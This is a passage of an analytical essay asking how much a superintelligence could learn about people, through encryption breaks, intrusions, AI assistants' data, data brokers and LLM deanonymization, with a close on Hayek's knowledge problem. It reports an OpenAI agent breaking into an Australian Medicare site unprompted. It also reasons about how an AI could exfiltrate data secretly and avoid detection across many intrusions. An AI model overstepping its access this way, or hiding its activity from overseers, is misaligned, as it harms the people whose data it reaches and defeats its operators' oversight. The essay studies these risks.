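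This calculation assumes that each key is broken separately, but many connections use the same curve, and an attacker can share some of the work among them. With the best known general method, breaking a million keys on one curve takes only about 1,000 times as much work as breaking one. If the hypothetical 2^85 attack scaled the same way, a million keys would take about 1,200 years, or an average of 11 hours each. A machine a thousand times faster could break them all in a little over a year. Nobody outside the companies and the government knows whether the reported attack allows any work to be shared across keys.

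In 2015 David Adrian and colleagues examined an older form of key exchange in which many servers used the same few large prime numbers. An attacker could do one very long calculation for a prime, then reuse the result to quickly break individual connections that relied on that prime. They estimated that a government could do one such calculation and that it would expose connections to 18 percent of the million most popular HTTPS sites. A second calculation would expose connections to two thirds of the VPN servers they examined.

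### Harvest now, decrypt later

An observer who cannot decrypt traffic today can store it and wait for a mathematical discovery that makes decryption possible, and the senders could do nothing to prevent that. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later." The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. According to the reports of December 7, US officials fear that China could eventually decrypt material it has stolen over about 15 years.

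The NSA has had similar plans. Its internal rules, leaked in 2013, let it keep encrypted communications for as long as they were useful for codebreaking, even after it would normally have had to delete them.

An observer with limited storage would have to be selective. The connections of a few thousand diplomats would be an obvious choice and easy to store. A random family's connections were probably either never collected or deleted within days. A superintelligence that learned to break elliptic curves in 2027 would therefore gain only the past traffic that governments and criminals had chosen to save, and only if it could get into their archives.

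Some secrets also lose their value quickly. Knowing a company's quarterly profits is worth a great deal the day before it announces them and almost nothing the day after, but an informant's name can remain dangerous for a lifetime. If someone needs a message sent in 2026 to stay secret for 20 years, its encryption has to withstand every discovery made before 2046.

### Replacing the key exchange

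Engineers have replaced key exchange before signatures because future discoveries could expose recorded traffic. Someone who learns to forge signatures in 2030 cannot use that ability to read a conversation from 2026. Ryan notes that most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM, and that Signal and Apple's iMessage use it.

Cloudflare Radar tracks how much of the traffic reaching Cloudflare's network uses post-quantum key exchange. The share was about 2 percent in early 2024 and had passed half of human traffic by late October 2025. It has probably risen since, because Apple turned on support for its devices in September 2025. The figure covers only the connection between a visitor and Cloudflare. The connection from Cloudflare to the website's own server uses a separate key exchange, which may not be post-quantum.

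Most of these connections combine ML-KEM with an elliptic curve, and an attacker has to break both to find the key. If the curves turn out to be weak, the combination is still as strong as ML-KEM, but it would no longer have a backup, and the lattice papers would become more important. In two months, AI researchers reportedly made progress against elliptic curves and certainly made progress against the lattice mathematics behind ML-KEM, though the lattice attack needs a quantum computer and is far too slow to be practical. CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and standardizing more alternatives, even if they are less efficient.

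Organizations have announced these dates for the rest of the change:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | New equipment for US national security systems must use post-quantum methods |
| March 15, 2027 | Chrome stops trusting certificate companies' P-256 keys |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI finish moving their own systems |
| 2029 | Google's target for its own systems |
| 2030 | Deadline for US federal agencies, previously 2035 |

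Some equipment will miss these dates. The NSA warns that the signatures protecting firmware, the basic software built into a device, may be impossible to change after purchase, so owners may have to replace the hardware. An observer in the 2030s would probably still find old routers, factory controllers and company networks that relied on elliptic curves, long after most people's phones and browsers had stopped relying on them.

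### Would the symmetric ciphers hold?

An attacker who breaks the key exchange gets the symmetric key and does not need to break AES. But if post-quantum key exchange remains secure, a superintelligence would have to attack the symmetric cipher directly. Aumasson, a cryptographer who helped design the BLAKE family of symmetric algorithms, is confident that language models will not succeed.

His main argument is that symmetric ciphers have very little mathematical structure to exploit. Public-key methods rely on a neat relationship between the public and private keys, which a clever mathematician may find another way to use, whereas designers of symmetric ciphers try to eliminate every pattern. BLAKE3, for example, mixes data by repeating three simple operations that interfere with one another, and he sees no simpler way to describe the result. He adds that most attacks on such ciphers belong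 to one family, based on finding small statistical traces that a change in the input leaves in the output. Finding these traces often takes experiments as well as reasoning. Researchers have explored this family of attacks thoroughly, and have spent thousands of hours attacking the leading ciphers, mostly without success.

The safety margin is large too. The best published attack on all ten rounds of AES-128, from 2011, takes about 2^126 steps, roughly a quarter of the work of trying every key. If a superintelligence found an attack a billion times faster than that, it would still need about 2^96 steps, or around 2,500 years at 10^18 steps a second. With 256-bit keys, it would need a much greater improvement.

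On July 31, Aumasson also predicted more broadly that language models would not break any established cryptographic scheme. If the reports about elliptic curves are correct, that prediction was in doubt within months. They would not undermine his narrower argument about symmetric ciphers, because elliptic curves have the kind of structure he thinks an attacker can exploit.

But some of his reasons are weaker against a superintelligence than against the models of 2026. An AI agent can already run experiments. Researchers can claim to have explored the territory only if they know how large it is, and elliptic curves had also survived some 40 years of study. Messy designs have failed before. MD5, a hash function (a method of computing a short fingerprint of a file), was built from the same kinds of simple operations as BLAKE3, and much of the internet relied on it. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues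 showed how to produce two files with the same MD5 fingerprint. In 2012 researchers found that Flame, a spying program, had used an unpublished variant of such an attack, so someone had discovered it and kept it secret.

Human checking is also less reliable than it looks. Earlier in 2026, Aumasson asked language models to check the security proofs in papers from EUROCRYPT, a leading cryptography conference. The models found errors in most of the proofs, though a faulty proof can still have a true conclusion.

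Nobody can put a reliable probability on a superintelligence breaking AES. Greater intelligence would help a superintelligence find a shortcut if one exists, but could not create one. People and current AI have found nothing close, which is some evidence that no shortcut exists. If AES stayed secure but every public-key method were broken, people who had exchanged keys in advance could still communicate secretly. A phone's SIM card already contains a symmetric key shared with the carrier, and a bank could deliver keys to its branches by hand. But a customer visiting an unfamiliar online shop would have no safe way to send a card number.

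## Could it get the same information without intercepting traffic?

A superintelligence could learn about the woman's diagnosis without intercepting traffic or breaking encryption if it had access to any one of the places that hold the information. When she writes to her brother about it on Signal, both phones hold the message in readable form. The hospital keeps her test results on its own servers. If she asks a chatbot what the results mean, the company that runs it receives her question and anything she pastes in.

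The best reply to the claim that encryption would keep a superintelligence ignorant of human affairs is that the system might not need to intercept traffic. It might instead break into computers that hold readable data, obtain the data from people and companies that already have it, or infer private facts from text that anyone can read.

### Software flaws and AI

A reported software flaw normally receives an entry, known as a CVE, in a public catalog. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by November 13. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search code for flaws.

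Much of the increase in 2026 probably consists of older flaws that nobody had noticed, since programmers are unlikely to have made twice as many mistakes that year. There is no reason to think the searchers have now found all the older flaws. A superintelligence would presumably find more, and it would not have to report them.

VulnCheck says attackers use only about 1.4 percent of the flaws in the catalog. That share has stayed steady while the total has doubled, so the number of exploited flaws has also about doubled. In July the share was about 1 percent for flaws that AI had discovered, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). Google's much smaller count of exploited flaws also rose, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026).

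Google's researchers think attackers are mostly getting faster at using flaws that someone else has published. The average time from publication to attack fell from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026, according to a Recorded Future adviser quoted by Carrier Management (2026).

Defenders can use the same tools, but fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by November 9, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 reported findings in other people's software, of which the company's public ledger marked 217 as fixed. VulnCheck is critical of the project, and many of the findings were duplicates or still awaiting review. By a later count, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), the company had identified 5,087 vulnerabilities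 in 680 open-source projects and confirmed repairs for 629 findings.

Anthropic plans to cut the time that the people who maintain this software get before it publishes a flaw, from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). But the rush to patch seems to be breaking things. Hendrix and Faler's *Bugmageddon?* (2026) lists outages in a single week of November at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA.

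### What AI agents reached in 2026

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to study medical spending. Nobody had told it to break in. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government health agency. It then got into the Medicare site, where it read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

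The agent got into a computer belonging to Services Australia, which owns the site and holds data on nearly the whole population (about 27.5 million people, according to ANAO, the national audit office). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, personal information or passwords, and no one has reported otherwise.

Detection was very slow. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs, and emailed Services Australia on September 10. The agency's staff confirmed the flaw five days later. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, quotes a security researcher who points out that one of the best-resourced AI companies in the world did not see its own agent doing this as it happened.

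Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that in a deliberate test in October, the security startup Cathedral's agents entered Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems through other companies' business software. Cathedral says the agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic says they did not reach its source code, its models' trained parameters or customers' conversations with Claude.

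The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says it detected some of the activity through its own monitoring before Cathedral reported it, that it shut off access the same day, and that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security. But for someone trying to understand a company, its meeting transcripts and internal messages could be more useful than its source code. The transcripts also made spoken conversations searchable, because someone had chosen to record them.

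### The cost of breaking in everywhere

One successful intrusion can give hackers access to thousands of organizations without revealing much about most of them. In 2020 hackers working for Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to network software from the company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed it, but the hackers went further into only about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. They had to work out where each victim kept valuable data and how to copy it without attracting attention, and they had a limited number of people.

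AI agents could do much of that work. If every break-in took 12 hours, as Cathedral's did, a system running 10,000 at a time would break into a million organizations in 50 days. It would learn far less than that suggests, because many targets would be harder and getting into a firm's sales software is only a first step. A hospital, a shipping company and a tax office run different programs, often old ones that someone has adapted by hand. Computers on isolated networks are even harder to reach.

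The risk of discovery also adds up. Suppose each intrusion has only a 1 percent chance of detection. If the chances are independent, a system that breaks into 500 organizations has less than a 1 percent chance of avoiding detection entirely:

0.99^500 ≈ 0.007.

In practice the chances are linked, because the system would probably reuse its methods. Once one victim understands how the intruder got in, it can warn the others, and the software's maker can repair the flaw. In 2019 WhatsApp discovered that customers of the Israeli company NSO Group were using a flaw in the app to install spyware on phones. The spyware could read messages on the phone, so end-to-end encryption did not protect them. WhatsApp repaired the flaw and notified roughly 1,400 people whose phones the attackers had targeted. A superintelligence could keep many unknown flaws in reserve and use a different one for each group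 of targets, but it would still lose some as people found and repaired them.

Intruders benefit when a few companies hold many people's data. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to open mailboxes at 22 organizations, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. In 2024 thieves took six months of call and text records for nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers from a cloud service where the carrier had stored them, without breaking into any customer's phone. Breaking into a few dozen companies like these would be a much more productive way to learn about whole populations than attacking people one at a time, though these companies also tend to have the best security teams.

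Experts do not agree on whether AI will help attackers more than defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments for each side. For example, attackers can choose their targets and need only one success, while defenders design their own networks and can watch what happens on them. Lohn finds the field too varied for a single answer, but in his analysis defenders can also use AI. If a superintelligence were far ahead of every tool the defenders had, most of their advantages would shrink, although they could still unplug a machine.

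### What people give AI assistants

A system could get personal data without intercepting traffic if people trusted it with that data. People type personal details into AI assistants and upload contracts, medical letters and photographs. They can also connect an email account, a calendar or a file store, from which the assistant fetches whatever it needs. Someone who connects her email to find the date of one appointment may give the assistant access to 15 years of correspondence. Some assistants are part of a phone's operating system and can read the phone's messages, and others join video meetings to take notes.

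OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week. A study by the company and outside economists found that in July of that year about 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 2.6 billion a day. That is less than 3 percent of the 100 billion messages a day that WhatsApp reported in 2020, but people may tell a chatbot things they would not tell anyone they know. These figures count all ChatGPT users, and probably far fewer have connected an email account.

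Companies have a strong reason to increase that number. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an essay on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers will give AI all the data they can because an assistant that can read email and use the web earns more money. The essay adds that skeptics once expected developers to keep a dangerous AI away from the outside world, but developers now routinely connect their systems to the internet. This is a good argument about motives, but access to each customer's data is different from having everyone's data in one place.

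Each copy of a model starts a conversation with only the information from its training and whatever its operator gives it. A copy reading a woman's medical letter can't see what another copy is reading in her brother's inbox. To combine what a billion copies had seen, a superintelligence would need somewhere to store it all. It could use the company's logs if it could search them. Otherwise, the copies would have to secretly send their notes somewhere, and the more they sent, the more likely the company's engineers would be to notice.

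Outsiders can also obtain those logs. In November 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the *New York Times* and other publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, as evidence in a copyright case.

### Matthew Green on AI and end-to-end encryption

Matthew Green argued in *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025) that AI assistants could undo much of the privacy people have gained since messaging apps adopted end-to-end encryption. That encryption succeeded partly because servers could deliver or store messages without reading them. An AI model has to read a message to summarize or answer it. Most phones are too weak to run the best models, so they have to send the readable text to a server.

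The encryption still does exactly what its designers promised, because it guarantees only that nobody can read the message on its way to the other person's phone. What happens to the message after that is up to the recipient. Green gives the example of a group chat in which one member turns on a service that uploads everything the member receives. The others may never know. If each member of an eight-person group had a 10 percent chance of using such a service, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them did would be

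1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 0.57, or 57 percent.

So a careful person can lose the protection of encryption through other people's choices.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs AI models on servers designed so that even Apple can't see the data they process. The servers use Apple's own chips and will start only software that Apple has approved. Each server sends the phone a fingerprint of the software it is running, and the fingerprint must also appear in a public log, so Apple can't secretly substitute a version that keeps copies. The servers erase the data after each request, and successive requests go to different machines at random. Outside researchers can inspect the published software for mistakes. Google and WhatsApp announced similar systems in 2025.

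Green thinks Apple's system is much better than sending readable data to an ordinary server that employees can presumably log into, but gives a far weaker guarantee than encryption. It gathers a huge amount of valuable data in one place, and its safety depends on Apple getting a lot of complex hardware and software right. Fully homomorphic encryption, a mathematical alternative, lets a server calculate with data it cannot read, but Green says it works only for very small models and expects that to remain true for a long time.

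Private processing would also make it harder for a superintelligence to pool what its copies read, since each server deletes the conversation afterward. An assistant could still misuse the data during the conversation. If it can send email, for instance, it could send information to someone else.

Green worries more about who controls the assistant. Once a capable agent can read everything on someone's phone, a government could demand the right to question it. The police might ask whether the owner seems to be cheating on their taxes, and argue that this protects privacy because no officer reads the files. They could do this whether the model ran on the phone or on Apple's special servers. A superintelligence that gained control of the assistants could likewise question every phone and collect only the answers. A thousand words about each of 5 billion people would take up about 30 terabytes,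 which would fit on a single large drive.

### Cloud companies and data brokers

People who never use a chatbot still leave readable data with companies. Besides email, Microsoft can read most of the documents that businesses store with it. Apple offers end-to-end encryption for iPhone backups, but users have to turn it on. Without it, a backup can include the key to the owner's iMessages. The NSA got much more from companies under PRISM than from tapping the internet backbone because companies hold so much data in readable form. A cloud company that ran its own superintelligence could give it all of this data without anyone outside the company noticing, although the company would risk lawsuits and losing customers.

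Data brokers collect and sell information about people who are not their customers, much of it from phone apps. When an app has space for an ad, it may send the phone's advertising number and location to an auction, where many companies bid for the space. The losing bidders receive the data too, and some have kept it. The US Federal Trade Commission said in 2024 that one broker, Gravy Analytics, claimed to process more than 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices. A month later, hackers said they had broken into the company and stolen location data.

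The records can be traced to individuals even though, as brokers often point out, they carry no names. Very few people can own a phone that is at one address every night and at another every working day. An older study of a mobile phone dataset found that four points in space and time were enough to single out 95 percent of the people in it. Linking the locations to a name then takes one more record, such as a property register.

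US law restricts the government much more when it demands such data than when it buys it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's past locations from a phone carrier. Government lawyers have argued that the ruling does not cover data that anyone can buy. Critics call this gap the commercial data loophole. In January 2024 the NSA confirmed that it buys records of Americans' internet connections without a warrant, so some of the metadata that an eavesdropper would collect from cables is for sale. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required a court order for many of these purchases, but the Senate did not pass it.

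Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that access to commercial language models gives the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could use against Americans. The models matter because purchased data comes in huge, badly organized files. An analyst used to need weeks to connect a location trail to a name, an employer and a set of social media posts, the kind of matching Ball imagined in the protest scenario.

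A software system with money could probably buy a good deal of this information by itself. In 2023, researchers at Duke University posed as ordinary customers and bought data about American military personnel, including some health and financial details, for as little as 12 cents a record. At that price, one record for each of about 270 million American adults would cost about $32 million. Buying that many records would attract attention, and the records would contain errors. The data would also be much better for Americans than for people in countries with few data brokers or strict privacy laws.

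### Identifying people from what they write in public

A close reader can infer some private facts from public text. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for personal attributes such as age, location, occupation and income. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", an unusual maneuver for which Melbourne is famous, which suggests the writer lives there. The best model, GPT-4, was right on its first guess about 85 percent of the time. That score measures agreement with people who had studied the same users' comments, so a wrong answer could count as correct if the comments misled both them and the model.

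Knowing that someone is a 34-year-old architect in Melbourne does not yet identify them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify people from their posts. The researchers started with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, who had linked their real LinkedIn profiles. They used a model to remove names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of each user's posts and let it search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 users, a recall of 67 percent, and named the wrong person for 25. Its precision (the share of its guesses that were right) was therefore 90 percent. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

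These users had chosen to reveal who they were, so they may have been less careful than people who want to stay anonymous. In a more realistic test, the researchers used interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent examined the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. As far as the researchers could tell, it correctly identified nine of them, a recall of 27 percent, and made two wrong guesses.

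To search larger groups, Lermen and colleagues built a four-step process. A model summarizes what each account reveals, software shortlists the accounts with the most similar summaries, a stronger model compares the candidates, and the system guesses only if its confidence is high enough. The table shows the results of three experiments.

| Task | Accounts searched | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
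| Match 987 LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | About 89,000 | 45.1% | 99% |
| Match two halves of a Reddit user's history, at least a year apart | 10,000 | About a third | 99% |
| Match Reddit users across film forums by their opinions of films | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |

An older statistical method found only 0.1 percent of the LinkedIn users at the same precision. The film results were much lower because about half of the users had mentioned only one film in both places. People who write a lot are much easier to find. When the researchers accepted 90 percent precision, recall was 3.1 percent for users with one film in common and 48.1 percent for those with ten or more.

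A larger pool of accounts offers only modest extra protection. As the pool of Hacker News accounts grew from 1,000 to 89,000, recall at 90 percent precision fell from 68 to 55 percent. Lermen and colleagues project recall of about 27 percent with 100 million accounts, but that pool would be more than a thousand times larger than any they tested.

In these experiments, everyone the system looked for was in the pool, but a real search would include many people who were not. The researchers estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method could find 9 percent of the matches at 90 percent precision. If it searched for matches to 10 million accounts, 1,000 of which had one, it would find 90. To maintain 90 percent precision, it could make only about 10 wrong guesses, or one per million accounts. But the researchers tested only about 5,000 accounts without a match, far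 too few to measure such a low error rate. If the true rate were one in 100,000, the test would probably have produced no errors, yet the real search would make about 100 wrong guesses, and fewer than half of its identifications would be right.

A superintelligence would read more carefully and might use clues that these models missed, such as habits of punctuation. It could also check its guesses against bought or stolen data. But it could not identify who wrote a few generic comments if thousands of people might just as easily have written them. This method also reveals nothing about someone who never posts and whom nobody else writes about.

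### Comparing the routes

| Source | Whom it covers | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Potentially anyone with data on a connected computer | Mistakes by software makers and security staff |
| Assistants and cloud companies | Billions of account holders and the people who write to them | Permission from users and companies, or an order from a government |
| Data brokers | People whose apps share data, perhaps a billion phones | App makers and brokers willing to sell, and laws that let them |
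| Public text | People who post, and people others write about | What the writers have already disclosed |

The data held by companies that run assistants and cloud services would give a superintelligence the most information about the most people for the least effort. These companies have already collected the data, stored it in readable form and built tools to search it. If one of them gave the system access to its archives, the system would learn more about that company's customers' private lives than it could by monitoring every cable in the world without being able to decrypt the traffic. It would learn much less about a rival's customers, or about a ministry that ran its own servers.

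That access also depends most on other people's cooperation. A company can keep the model away from its archives, customers can disconnect their email, and a court can forbid the arrangement. A system that its operators did not trust would have to break into other systems, which needs no one's permission but risks discovery with each new target. It could use public text almost unnoticed, and people cannot easily withdraw that text. Someone who deletes ten years of forum posts has no control over the copies that search engines, archives and AI companies have already made.

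## What would a complete record of the network leave out?

An observer who could copy and decrypt every byte that crossed the internet would still have no record of anything that people never typed, photographed or said near a connected microphone.

### Speech, paper and people who are offline

Most conversation leaves no record. In 2007 Matthias Mehl and colleagues reported that students who wore small recorders spoke about 16,000 words a day. If 7 billion people speak an average of only 10,000, they say 70 trillion words a day. The 25 billion minutes of phone calls in the earlier estimate contain less than 4 trillion, so someone who heard every call would hear about 5 percent of what people say. Video meetings and voice messages would add some.

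Much of the rest is small talk, but it also includes important decisions, partly because people often avoid making records they expect others to read. In 2003 Tony Blair's chief of staff told an inquiry that Downing Street typically held about 17 meetings a day and took minutes at about three. An observer might still learn what a meeting decided from later emails, but it would have more trouble learning which arguments persuaded people or what they agreed not to do.

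A lot of older information exists only on paper. The US National Archives holds more than 13 billion pages and aimed to digitize 500 million of them, less than 4 percent, by 2026.

Some people deliberately stay off the network. Osama bin Laden's house in Pakistan had no telephone or internet connection, and couriers carried his messages by hand. The CIA found him by tracing one of the couriers, and it grew more suspicious because such a large, expensive house had no connection. So avoiding the network can attract attention, but only from an observer that has some other reason to look at the house.

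Far more people are offline because they are poor or live in places with bad connections. ITU estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 percent of the world's population, are using the internet in 2026, and 2 billion are not. In low-income countries, only 32 percent are online, and only 57 percent of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone. Other people's records, such as a clinic's register or a cousin's photographs, may include someone who is offline, but an observer would learn much less from them than from the person's own phone. ITU counts anyone who has used the internet in the past three months as a user, so some of the 6.3 billion leave very few traces.

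### Networks cut off from the internet

The US military keeps secret material on a network called SIPRNet and top-secret material on another called JWICS. Neither connects directly to the public internet, but some of their long-distance traffic runs over fiber that the government leases from commercial carriers. An observer that could tap any cable and break any cipher could read that traffic, but it would not see a message between two desks in the same building or a file that nobody sent anywhere.

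People can carry data across the gap in either direction. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, probably reached the plant's isolated computers on USB drives that someone carried in. Chelsea Manning, a US Army analyst, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables from SIPRNet and carried them out. WikiLeaks began publishing them in 2010.

The Pentagon has made deals to run commercial language models on its classified networks, which are isolated from the internet. These deals could put a copy of a superintelligence inside those networks. That copy could read whatever its operators let it reach, but a person or a device would have to carry its findings to the copies outside.

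### Hayek on dispersed knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known argument that no central record can contain what matters about an economy. He was writing against central planning. If someone had all the relevant facts, he wrote, the problem of finding the best use of resources would be "purely one of logic". But he argued that nobody ever has them all, because they exist only as scattered and often contradictory pieces in the minds of millions of people.

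Hayek was thinking more of knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place" than of scientific knowledge. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for half-empty steamers. The shipper's knowledge becomes worthless after a few days. Hayek argued that statistics cannot capture such knowledge, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences.

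Prices let people benefit from what others know. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less tin. Few of them need to know why it became scarce. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications network that passes on only the most essential information.

In a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), Hayek went further and argued that competition uncovers facts that would otherwise stay unknown. He said that much of what people know is an ability to notice certain conditions, which they can use effectively only when they can learn from the market what others want. For example, a carpenter may not think of turning an old barn into a workshop until the price of furniture doubles. An observer could not find the plan before then because the carpenter would not have thought of it yet.

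### Lange's reply

In the 1930s, the Polish economist Oskar Lange responded to the objection, which he attributed to Hayek and Lionel Robbins, that nobody could solve the thousands of equations needed to plan an economy. He proposed that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything in short supply and lowering the price of anything in surplus. In a 1967 essay, Lange wrote that his answer would now be "so what's the trouble?", because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He called the market a computing device from before the electronic age.

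A small example shows what this reply achieves. Suppose it takes half a ton of coal to make a ton of steel and a tenth of a ton of steel to mine a ton of coal. Customers want 95 tons of steel. The planner has to find amounts of steel (s) and coal (c) that satisfy

s = 95 + 0.1c and c = 0.5s.

The answer is 100 tons of steel and 50 tons of coal. With a million products there would be a million equations. A standard method would solve them in very roughly a million cubed, or 10^18, steps, which the fastest supercomputers can do in about a second. Real planning problems are often harder, but Lange was right that computers would solve equations like these quickly.

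Now suppose the furnaces are old and really need 0.6 tons of coal for each ton of steel, and only the foreman knows. The 50 tons of coal make about 83 tons of steel, the mine uses 5 of them, and customers get 78 tons instead of 95. A faster computer would only produce the same wrong plan sooner. But an observer with access to the plant's coal orders and steel shipments could work out the true figure without asking the foreman. An observer can often infer local knowledge from records in this way, even when nobody has written it down.

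The table sorts the objections by what the planner lacks.

| Objection | What is missing | Would a superintelligence with every network record overcome it? |
|---|---|---|
| There are too many equations | Computing power | Largely |
| Statistics hide differences of place and quality | Detail lost in summarizing | Largely, because it could read each invoice |
| Circumstances change every day | Recent data | Only where people record changes promptly |
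| People cannot put some of what they know into words | Data nobody has written down | Sometimes, from the results of their actions |
| Competition reveals facts nobody knew | Data that does not exist yet | Not until somebody tries something |

Hayek's 1945 essay is almost entirely about missing data. He wrote that it was "just conceptually possible" for a single mind with all the information to reach the market's solution. In 1968 he also accepted that an economy could produce more if a computer had all the knowledge that anyone had or could acquire. *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* (Martinelli, 2024) cites the 1945 essay for the claim that a planner could not compute the right allocation even with all the data, but the essay does not support that claim.

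Lange made concessions about both computation and data. He thought some economies might be too complex for any computer, and that the market would have to confirm a computer's forecasts. He also pointed out that the television industry had created the demand for television sets, so a planner could not have found that demand in earlier records.

### Whether modern AI changes the answer

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens both obstacles, because it turns unspoken knowledge into data and lets one decision-maker process more of it. They model a company with a headquarters and local managers, such as a chain of cafés. If only the manager on the spot can have the local knowledge, the company does better when managers own their cafés' equipment. If AI can transfer that knowledge to headquarters, central ownership may be better. With two managers,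 it is certain to be better if

λ > 1 + 3α.

Here λ is how many times as valuable a manager's extra effort is when headquarters coordinates the cafés, and α is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could get without headquarters. If α is 0.2, coordination has to make the effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

Computing power is a separate factor in the model. With 100 managers and the same α, λ must exceed about 2.4 if headquarters can track only half the cafés, and about 1.2 if it can track them all.

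The paper's examples show that companies were collecting local knowledge long before modern AI. In 1987 Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite, so managers at headquarters could see what each store was selling. But Walmart had to decide what to record and build the network to collect it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI may still do badly in rare situations with little data, though they expect such cases to matter less as AI improves. Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, doubts that a model of a company can support sweeping conclusions about Hayek and planned economies. He adds that headquarters has unspoken knowledge too, so AI could just as well help café managers do without headquarters.

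*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a planner with two kinds of market in simulated economies. In five test economies, the planner's average score for harm and waste was 0.11, against 0.27 for the better market. But the simulation gave the planner a full table of what each industry needed from the others, and Fernández Salguero warns that this and other design choices favored the planner. The result fits Hayek's view that planning is easy for anyone who already has the data.

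Skeptics reply that data can never capture everything people know. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved at earlier meetings, but she could not list all these cues. The bank's file might contain a transcript and some accounts, but it would not record the handshake. The essay argues that no amount of processing power could reproduce her judgment. That is less convincing, because driving was once a standard example of a skill nobody could put into words, and the essay notes that computers now drive well. A camera in the room might capture most of the cues, but few such meetings are filmed.

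Records of sales also leave out most of what people want. A receipt may show that a hiker paid $5 for a bottle of water, but not that she would have paid $50. Lynne Kiesling argues in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* that economic calculation depends on personal judgments about what people would give up, and that data are only "an incomplete surrogate for knowledge". Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, go further, claiming that some of this knowledge emerges only when people trade what they own.

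The strongest example of what the record would leave out is demand for a product nobody has tried. According to Cosmos Institute, Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Sony co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. A superintelligence might have guessed better than Sony's researchers, but it could not have looked up the answer because most future buyers had never considered the question.

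All these arguments are about planning, but an eavesdropper does not have to plan anything. A planner who abolished markets would also abolish the prices that carry so much information. An observer leaves markets running, so it can see the price of tin rise, read the mining company's emails to find out why, and watch how customers respond. Hayek's argument is therefore a weaker objection to knowing about an economy than to running one, though it still means the observer would learn many facts only after people had acted on them.

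### Secrets and mysteries

Intelligence analysts make a similar distinction between secrets and mysteries. A secret, such as how many missiles the Soviet Union had, has an answer that someone could find out, while a mystery has no definite answer yet because it depends on future events. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Risks and Riddles*, Gregory Treverton, who later chaired the US National Intelligence Council, calls secrets "puzzles" and writes that an analyst can only frame a mystery, by identifying the important factors and judging how they might interact.

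The Cuban missile crisis involved both a secret and a mystery. According to the encyclopedia article *Intelligence and Counterintelligence*, American intelligence estimates had found no offensive weapons in Cuba until a spy plane discovered Soviet missiles there on October 14, 1962. The missiles were a secret that a single flight could reveal. Whether Nikita Khrushchev would remove them was a mystery, because his choice depended partly on what President Kennedy did next. Reading all of Khrushchev's mail that day would have shown what he was thinking, but not what he would decide two weeks later. This would be true even if chaos did not limit forecasting.

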